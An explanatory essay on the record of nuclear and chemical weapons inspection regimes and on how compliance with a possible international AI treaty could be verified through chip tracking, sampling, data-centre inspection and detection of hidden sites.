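Weapons inspectors check programmes that governments consider vital to their security, which most of these regimes leave out. They have often worked out what a government was hiding, but other governments have been slow to act. Iran's secret nuclear sites became public in August 2002, but the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. No international body has ever had the right to inspect the American or Russian nuclear arsenal. Only treaties between the two countries have limited those arsenals.

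### How IAEA safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states. These five countries also hold vetoes on the Security Council. Every other party to the treaty promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to put all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, which check that none of it goes into weapons. By mid-2025, 191 states had a safeguards agreement of some kind, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

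A state first declares what nuclear material it has and where, and hands over the designs of its facilities. Inspectors then compare each building with its design to check that nobody has adapted it for another use, as NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* explains.

The operator of each facility keeps accounts of its material, much as a bank does with money. From time to time the operator measures everything on site, and inspectors check the result against the books:

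material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A plant's plutonium records rarely balance exactly, because no measurement is perfect. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its records could be out by 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs, even if nobody had taken any.

The IAEA uses a unit called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state could make one nuclear explosive. The agency aims to detect the diversion of that amount within a set time, which depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon.

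| Material | Significant quantity | Time within which the IAEA aims to detect diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Inspectors can't stay at every site, so they put seals on containers and equipment and leave cameras running. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras. If a seal is broken, inspectors no longer know what happened to the material, though the break doesn't prove theft. Georgia Tech notes that inspectors can't simply resume from where they stopped after such a gap.

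The IAEA carries out routine inspections at declared facilities. In 2024 it made more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites. To decide how often to visit, analysts work out each route by which a state could obtain material for a bomb and how long it would take. Routes that take two years or less count as "near term" and receive the most attention, particularly if they involve plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

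The Additional Protocol, a separate agreement the IAEA introduced in 1997, is meant to uncover sites that a state hasn't declared. It requires a state to report much more, including research and the manufacture of some equipment, and gives inspectors access to more places. They can enter within 24 hours, and sometimes with two hours' notice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. They used this right 183 times in 2018. The protocol is voluntary, and in mid-2025, 47 of the 191 states had not brought it into force. It affects what the IAEA can conclude each year. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material.

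Nuclear inspection is fairly cheap. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) puts the safeguards budget for 2026 at €171.4 million, or 39% of the agency's regular operating budget. The IAEA has a core group of over 275 inspectors, and it counted 858 safeguards staff in total in 2022. But member states froze the regular budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027 even though the workload is growing, and some pay late. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, complained in *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* that members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of what they were due to pay for 2025.

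### From a finding to the Security Council

If inspectors can't get answers, the IAEA's Director General reports to its Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member governments. Diplomats from these governments vote on whether the inspectors' evidence shows "non-compliance". If they find that it does, the Board reports the state to the Security Council.

The IAEA can't fine a government or close a plant. It can withdraw technical help or suspend a state's membership privileges, but neither would deter a government determined to build a bomb. The IAEA's Statute bases the agency on the sovereign equality of its members, as the UN Charter does for the UN. The Security Council can do more, but only with nine of its fifteen votes and no veto. A state can also leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

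### Iraq before 1991

Iraq was an NPT member throughout the 1980s. IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings of the same complex, which the inspectors did not routinely enter. Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, and Iraq responded by putting more effort into the secret programme.

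After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to make one bomb from fuel that the IAEA was monitoring. Inspectors checked that fuel in November 1990 and found all of it. Iraq apparently meant to take it between two inspections, but the Gulf War began in January 1991 and stopped the work. The IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

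IAEA inspectors in Iraq had done what their agreement required and still missed the whole nuclear weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA's Board told the agency to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, and approved stronger measures between 1991 and 1993 (IAEA, 2013). The Additional Protocol came out of the same effort.

Other states could impose inspections on Iraq only because it had been defeated in the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and let inspectors go anywhere, while an embargo on its oil stayed in place. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors photographed lorries carrying hidden enrichment equipment. In September, Iraq held an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team had found documents on bomb design.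 But Iraq could not expel the inspectors for several years, and in that time they removed its weapons-usable nuclear material and destroyed the nuclear programme's main buildings.

Inspectors left Iraq in 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later despite this finding. Its own search found no such programme either, which showed that the inspectors had been right this time.

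### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let its safeguards agreement take effect until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Chemical analysis of samples that IAEA inspectors took at the Yongbyon nuclear complex showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that looked like stores of nuclear waste, and the waste could have revealed how much plutonium there was.

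This impressive detective work took less than a year. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to carry out a special inspection of the two sites, a right it has hardly ever used. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions, and China abstained even on the request.

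The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which suspended its withdrawal from the NPT a day before it was due to take effect. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze the plants at Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors. IAEA inspectors watched the frozen plants for eight years. The agreement broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea removed the seals and cameras in December and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it withdrew from the NPT, claiming that only one day of its original notice period remained.

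The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003. The Council did not impose sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had broken its agreement, left the treaty and, five days earlier, carried out its first nuclear test. The freeze had some value because it kept North Korea from separating more plutonium at Yongbyon, but North Korea has nuclear weapons today.

### Iran from 2002 to the US exit

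In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003 and by November had established that Iran had hidden work on uranium enrichment for 18 years. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels both reactors and bombs. A typical power reactor needs uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90%. The same machines, called centrifuges, can produce either.

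Britain, France and Germany tried to negotiate before taking the matter to the Security Council, and Iran paused enrichment while they talked. Sanctions came slowly:

| Step | Date | Time since the sites became public |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit Natanz | February 2003 | 6 months |
| Board finds non-compliance | September 2005 | 3 years 1 month |
| Board votes to report Iran to the Security Council | February 2006 | 3 years 6 months |
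| Council imposes its first sanctions | December 2006 | 4 years 4 months |
| Iran accepts long-term limits | July 2015 | 12 years 11 months |

By comparison, Euratom took 11 weeks to put the German fuel company under outside administration. The repeated-game model, in which slow detection made cheating worthwhile, assumed that punishment immediately followed detection. In Iran's case, most of the delay came after detection. Even if inspectors detected a violation within a month, a treaty could fail to deter cheating if its members then spent years discussing what to do.

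Some of that time went on serious diplomacy, and the pause in enrichment was a gain. But Iran was running only a few hundred centrifuges when the first sanctions began, and had installed about 19,000 by the time it accepted limits. From 2012, American and European sanctions on its oil and banks probably did more than the Council's measures to bring it to an agreement.

Under the 2015 deal, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage and let inspectors watch its programme more closely. In return, the Security Council and Western governments lifted most of the nuclear sanctions. Negotiators wanted to keep Iran about a year away from producing enough material for a bomb, so that other states would have time to respond.

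Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping the deal, but the United States left it in May 2018 and brought back its own sanctions. The Trump administration argued that the deal gave Iran too much and provided for too little inspection, as Wasil (2024) describes in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*. Nobody could penalise the United States for leaving. Iran waited a year before it began to exceed the deal's limits, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

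### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

The IAEA has spent years asking Iran about uranium traces found at undeclared sites. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025) showed that questions first raised in 2019 were still open in May 2025. The agency later estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on 13 June 2025. That much uranium would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 "significant quantities" of 25 kg each, which is why Iran is usually said to have had enough for ten bombs if it were enriched further.

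On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Few people disputed the inspectors' main conclusions, but the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage observed in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that "bombs are still falling" (Brundage). He added that the United States and Israel seemed to disagree about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is much harder for inspectors to establish.

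The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, which sanctions had never done. They also ended most of the inspections. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, as Xinhua reported in *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. They still don't know exactly where it is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). In July 2025 the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aimed to detect any diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but the agency has now been unable to check the stock for about 18 months.

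UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 after Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal. It allowed any government still in the deal to complain that Iran was breaking it. The old Security Council resolutions would then come back after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A veto can normally protect an accused state, but here it could only block the vote to keep the resolutions suspended. Russia and China rejected the result as invalid, which probably weakened the sanctions in practice but did not prevent them.

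The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors did return to many undamaged sites that autumn. In February 2026 the agency stopped all its checks inside Iran, as its Director General, Rafael Grossi, told its Board in June (2026). A new war began on 28 February. According to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June on ending the war, and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead. But Iran did not open the bombed sites.

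On 9 September the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, nearly 15 months after finding non-compliance. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reported a vote of 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reported that Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

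The Council discussed Iran in October. Russia and China voted against putting it on the agenda but lost by 11 votes to 2, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The veto doesn't apply to procedural votes, so a permanent member can block a decision but not an embarrassing discussion.

As of late November, inspectors had seen only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn attacks on the sites, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). But Grossi had told the Board in June that an attack on any nuclear facility was unacceptable. Iran has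 an obvious motive for keeping inspectors away from its uranium, but its complaint points to a real difficulty. A government that expects an attack whatever the inspectors report has less reason to let them in, and may fear that their reports will help the attacker choose targets.

### Chemical weapons in Syria and Russia

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroy their chemical weapons and don't make new ones. Unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the convention applies the same rules to every member, including the United States, Russia and China. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both under OPCW inspection.

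The convention also lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state. The inspected state gets 12 hours' warning and has no right to refuse. On paper this is a stronger power than anything the IAEA has. But no member is known to have asked for one since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments may fear that an inspection will find nothing and embarrass them, or that the inspected state will demand one in return. They may also not want to reveal how they learned about a site.

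Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by the following summer. This was a large achievement, and it probably would not have happened without the threat or Russia's help in arranging the deal. But Syria had not declared everything, and its forces used chemical weapons again.

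A joint UN and OPCW team attributed several chemical attacks to the Syrian government. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions, and in November Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In 2018 the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto there, voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for further attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the heaviest penalty the OPCW ever imposed on the country. The investigators got better access only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

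Russia has fared better than its ally. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and imposed sanctions. According to Wasil, the OPCW had not opened a formal investigation of Russia as of November that year. At Ukraine's request, OPCW experts tested samples from the front and found a riot-control agent that the convention bans in war, but their task did not include identifying who had used it. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council in a 2023 election, which was possible because the council has no permanent seats. Russia lost some influence as a result, but nothing it needed for the war.

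### The five states that choose what to show

The five nuclear-weapon states have safeguards agreements, but these are "voluntary offers". Each state decides which civil facilities to offer, and the IAEA picks a few of them to inspect. A state can later remove material from safeguards. The agency's annual conclusion for these countries therefore covers only material in the selected facilities. The agency concludes that this material either stayed in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements", as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International.

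The offers began as a gesture to countries such as West Germany and Japan, which worried during the NPT negotiations that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The United States and the United Kingdom promised to accept inspections of their civil plants too. The arrangement is defensible, because a country with thousands of warheads has no need to steal fuel from a power station, and checking its civil plants thoroughly would waste the IAEA's money.

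International inspectors check Japan's plutonium far more thoroughly than the material of any country known to have used nuclear weapons or threatened to. India called the NPT discriminatory, stayed out and built nuclear weapons. It now trades with most of the world, and the IAEA inspects only the facilities India has agreed to submit. States with the talent to build their own models would probably make the same objection to an AI agreement that required inspections of every laboratory except those in the United States and China.

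### American and Soviet inspectors

The two largest nuclear powers did accept intrusive inspection, but from each other. The arms agreements of the 1970s relied mostly on satellites. On-site inspection began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Each side's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles, 2,692 in total by 1991. Soviet inspectors lived near a former missile plant in Utah, and American inspectors stayed outside a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, to check what came out.

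The START treaty, signed in 1991, extended inspection to long-range missiles. New START, which replaced it in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. It allowed each country 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places with only non-deployed ones. Inspectors at a missile base chose one missile to examine. Their hosts opened its nose, keeping the warheads under covers, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. They could confirm how many warheads the missile carried without learning how the warheads worked.

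Mutual inspection had no judge and no penalties. Each side complied mainly because it wanted to keep inspecting the other, which made the agreement close to self-enforcing. Inspection also gave both countries information they could not get from satellites, which can be used to count silos but not the warheads on each missile.

The INF Treaty suggests how hard it is to settle an accusation of cheating without inspectors. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, as its terms provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. They argued for five years without settling the facts, and the United States withdrew in 2019. American intelligence may well have been right about the missile, but the two countries had no neutral or agreed way to show it.

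New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, complaining that Western travel restrictions over the war in Ukraine put its inspectors at a disadvantage. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though he said it would respect the treaty's limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data, but it had no stronger remedy under the treaty.

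Without inspections, Washington became less certain about Russia's warheads. *After New START* (2026) says American officials reported Russia below the limits until the treaty expired. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the official report on 2024 said Russia was "probably close" to the warhead limit and "may have exceeded" it by a small number for part of the year. A small excess would not have changed the military balance. The doubt matters more, because 18 inspections a year had helped to resolve such questions.

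New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year, without any verification. President Trump said at first that the offer sounded like a good idea, but on the day the treaty expired he called for a new one instead (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*). He wanted China to join, but China refused. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward" (RFE/RL, 2026).

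Russia said within days that it would keep to the old limits for as long as the United States did, according to Fox News. In *Nukes Without Limits*, the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking. But their arsenals had no binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, and neither country had a right to inspect the other's. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that if both sides abandoned the limits, Russia could add warheads to its existing missiles faster than the United States could, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. If she is right, the United States has a reason to keep to the limits even without a treaty.

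### What inspectors can find and what states will do

Measured by the six powers, the usual arrangements are weak, and the one strong case followed a military defeat.

| | Binds without consent | Compels information and entry | Stops an activity | Penalty larger than the gain | Independent decision | Prevents exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
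| OPCW | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| New START | No | Until 2020 | No | No | No | No |
| UN inspections in Iraq, 1991–98 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Probably | No | Yes, for several years |

Detection has the better record. Inspectors are good at tracking material a state has declared and at finding inconsistencies in its declarations, as they did in North Korea. They have been worse at finding secret sites on their own. A war exposed Iraq's programme, exiles made Iran's public, and satellites helped in North Korea. Inspectors then turned those leads into evidence that most governments accepted. This record probably understates their value, since nobody can count the governments that never started a programme because they expected to be caught. Inspection also works well when a state wants to be believed. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before disclosing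 the programme in 1993. The IAEA could check its account because the government opened its records.

Powerful states can be inspected as effectively as weaker ones, but only while they consent. American and Soviet (later Russian) officers inspected each other's missiles for about three decades. That work was easier because missiles, unlike copies of an AI model, are large and easy to count, so an AI inspectorate might start at a disadvantage compared with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

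Enforcement has been slow and uneven even against weaker states. Iraq disarmed after losing a war, Syria gave up most of its chemical weapons under threat of war, and Iran accepted limits after years of economic pressure. The United States later resumed that pressure while Iran was complying. North Korea continued its programme until it had a bomb, and other states then became much more cautious about using force against it. A government that studied these cases might conclude that the safest course is to finish a weapon quickly. That course could be more tempting with advanced AI if a project takes months instead of decades.

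No international body has enforced an arms agreement against any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Russia, the United States and China have also used their position to protect friendly states, so a state with a reliable protector on the Council gets some of the same immunity. The clause that restored sanctions on Iran got round this by requiring a Council vote to keep the sanctions lifted, which any permanent member could veto. The permanent members agreed to the clause in 2015 because it could be used only against Iran.

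## Could a state's AI programme be inspected?

A trained AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy, so most proposals would have inspectors monitor the chips that produce it. Inspectors could start counting chips in declared data centres as soon as governments let them in. Proving what those chips had computed would require technology that nobody has finished building. A hidden data centre with fewer than about 10,000 advanced chips might also escape notice.

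### What an inspector would measure

An AI treaty might ban training runs above a certain size, or require every frontier model to pass agreed tests before wide release. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of such rules into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared computing took place as described, that the test results are genuine, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

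Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. This limit protects the privacy of ordinary researchers and companies, but it leaves out any military use that needs fewer chips.

Inspectors monitoring a training run could learn more than its size. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists what they could also check, namely the training data (whether it included code for breaking into computers, for example), the share of training done by trial and error, and the finished model's test scores. Governments would still have to choose the right limits, and a model that stayed within all of them could still be dangerous.

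### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, which they call layers. What each layer could expose depends on what it has to see.

| Layer | What it could detect | How ready it is | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Some features are common, but using them for a treaty poses unsolved problems | Potentially everything the chip does |
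| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Needs development, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Parts of the model and its data |
| Sensors for power use and similar signs, with re-runs of declared work | Computing that the declared work doesn't explain | Needs sensors and computers that both sides trust | Little from the sensors, but a re-run needs the model, code and data |
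| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation, including hidden sites | Could start soon | Whatever the informant knows |
| Interviews with staff | Any violation, including hidden sites | Could start soon | Knowledge unrelated to the treaty |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Already in use | Whatever the agency can obtain |

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify an agreement alone, and that several would back each other up. If three layers each missed half of all violations, and their failures were unrelated, only one violation in eight would get past all three. But a government that can scare its staff out of reporting violations can also coach them for interviews, so whistleblowing and interviews might well fail together.

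The proposal draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but many of the proposal's devices have never been built or tested. They expect that states could get round the first three layers until engineers make substantial progress.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready yet. A chip could one day prove roughly where it is by exchanging signals with servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But this works only if nobody can extract the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies. Inspectors could avoid relying on the key by counting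 the chips in person and leaving cameras on site.

Access can also help enforce some rules about what chips do. For instance, inspectors could require that each group of 128 chips has fast connections within the group but only a slow link to the outside. The link would carry a model's written answers but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check this without seeing any code. The method may stop working, because researchers are learning to train models over slow connections. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

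Relying on access shifts verification from an engineering problem towards a political one, because a government has to let foreign inspectors into its data centres more often when the technology can do less. Scher and Thiergart assume that leaders badly want an agreement.

### Inside a declared data centre

Suppose a government has declared a data centre with 20,000 chips, each about as fast as Nvidia's H100, which can do roughly 10^15 operations per second. Suppose also that a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 operations, the size at which California's law starts to apply. An inspection based on Shavit's design might go as follows.

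1. The inspectors count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a register that began at the factory. They check that their cameras have run without a gap since the last visit.
2. They draw a random sample of chips. For each one they confirm the serial number, which shows that the owner hasn't secretly sold the chip, and look for signs of tampering. A government that doesn't want inspectors near its machines could send the sampled chips to a neutral site, after removing sensitive parts such as storage.
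3. They read each chip's log. At random moments, the chip's built-in software has saved a copy of the part of the model in its memory and recorded a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. The inspectors see only the hash. The timing has to be random, or the operator could load a harmless model just before each recording.
4. The operator produces a record of the training run that led to each fingerprint, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The inspectors choose a few stretches of the run and repeat them on computers that both sides trust. If training from one saved version leads close to the next, the record is probably genuine.
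5. They add up the computing time and see how much remains unexplained.

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing power as the original, so inspectors can repeat only parts of it. Even if a state reported its run honestly, the repeated parts wouldn't match exactly, so inspectors need to allow a margin for error, and a state could try to hide cheating within that margin.

Running at full speed, the data centre's chips provide 7.3 million chip-days a year, and a forbidden run would take about 1.16 million. To rule one out, inspectors have to account for at least 84% of the year's computing time. But if the government has five such data centres, each with only 5% of its time unexplained, it could spread a forbidden run across all of them. Inspectors would therefore have to account for computing time across the whole country.

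Inspectors could carry out the first step today. The later steps depend on chips that keep trustworthy logs, and hundreds of thousands of older chips lack the security features to do this. Shavit also knew of no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. Scher and Thiergart call the computers that both sides trust "a tall order".

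### How many chips to check

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a share v of the chips is breaking the rule, the chance that n random checks all miss them is (1 − v)^n. For v = 1% and n = 300, that is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Share of chips breaking the rule | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
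|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of random checks inspectors need depends mainly on the share of chips used for a forbidden project. Because such a project needs a certain number of chips, that share falls as the total grows, and inspectors need more checks. In the imagined data centre, about 3,200 chips (16% of the total) could finish a forbidden run in a year, and 18 random checks would probably find at least one of them. If the same 3,200 chips were spread among 2 million, inspectors would need nearly 1,900 checks for the same chance of finding one.

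The calculation assumes that inspectors can pick any chip at random and test it reliably. If the host can steer them away from one room, the 300 checks won't detect anything hidden there. If the test misses half of the offending chips, the chance of success falls from 95% to 78%. If it wrongly flags one compliant chip in a thousand, 300 checks of an honest data centre will produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. Governments would then have to decide whether to act on a single bad result.

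Shavit estimated how many chip checks a year would give inspectors a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of about 10^25 operations, anywhere in the world, within a month of its end. His formula allows for chips that took part in the run but happened not to record it. With 10 million chips in use, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. With twice as many chips of the same speed, the organisation would need about twice as many inspectors but would still be small. The estimate covers only chips that the inspectors know about.

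### Finding undeclared data centres

A government that means to cheat would probably do it at a site that inspectors aren't monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared published methods of finding hidden sites and concluded that detection gets much harder when a site has fewer than about 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size draws around 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which is conspicuous on a small building.

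| H100s | Power | What is visible from above | Data centres at least this large, worldwide (2023 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | No separate estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary is thin. It comes from one program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do much better, with better images and other sources to check them against. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. They think a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, although the larger one would be difficult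 to conceal.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Ansari found no published estimate of how often inspectors monitoring power use would mistake other computing for AI training. They would also need the local electricity company's help, and a cheating government could block it.

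The research organisation Epoch AI uses public information, including land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of cooling equipment, to estimate how much computing a data centre can do, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Permits and company announcements can be incomplete, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check.

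Even so, Epoch AI has located the data centres for only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for the largest sites, so a determined search would find more. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Those could fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each, though no single government is likely to have them all.

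Running at full speed, 10,000 H100 chips could complete 10^26 operations in about four months. They would need more than three years to reach 10^27, the limit in two of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed. The strictest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training above 10^24 operations and monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. Satellites can't find groups that small, so the draft relies mainly on human sources and on keeping track of chips.

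Tracking is easiest for new chips. If every chip is registered when it leaves the factory, inspectors only have to search for chips that existed before the treaty, and those become less useful as they age. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, a US House committee passed a bill in 2026 that would require location tracking for exported advanced chips, amid reports that smuggled American chips were helping Chinese developers. Ansari cites an estimate that the servers for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million over several years.

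A hidden site also needs people to install the chips, repair the cooling and train the models. The sampling formula applies to them too. If 300 people know about a secret project, and each has an independent 1% chance of telling a foreign government, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, makes a similar point about projects scattered over many small sites. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* estimates that such a project would need tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians who might talk.

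But workers on a military project are not independent of one another, because the same officials have vetted them all and they all fear the same punishment. Iraq kept its nuclear weapons programme secret until the Gulf War.

### How ready the tools are

Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about what inspectors could do soon. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, and discussed three in detail. She rated a public database of news, company announcements and shipping records as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rated voluntary reports by AI developers as moderately feasible. She gave a low feasibility rating to a full inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the nearest equivalent of the IAEA's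 lists of nuclear material.

Ansari assessed 20 methods that rely on hardware and judged physical inspection ready to use. This is compatible with Krawec's finding, because Ansari asked mainly whether the technology works, while Krawec also asked who would have the authority to demand the information. No organisation can currently require a government or company to list its chips.

Ansari also found that the most useful methods for a treaty are the least mature, including cryptographic proof of how a model was trained and chips that measure their own computing. Programs that recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic have reached 95% accuracy, but in tests where the owners cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested them on someone trying to fool them.

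Chips that measure their own computing could take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to come into wide use. If the work began at the start of 2027, treaty inspectors might not have them until between 2032 and 2035. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that rules for data centres could become verifiable sooner, within a few years, partly by installing special-purpose checking hardware. Fitting equipment to existing data centres is faster than replacing the world's chips, and Scher and Thiergart thought one such device could be ready for installation in under two years. All these estimates assume serious investment.

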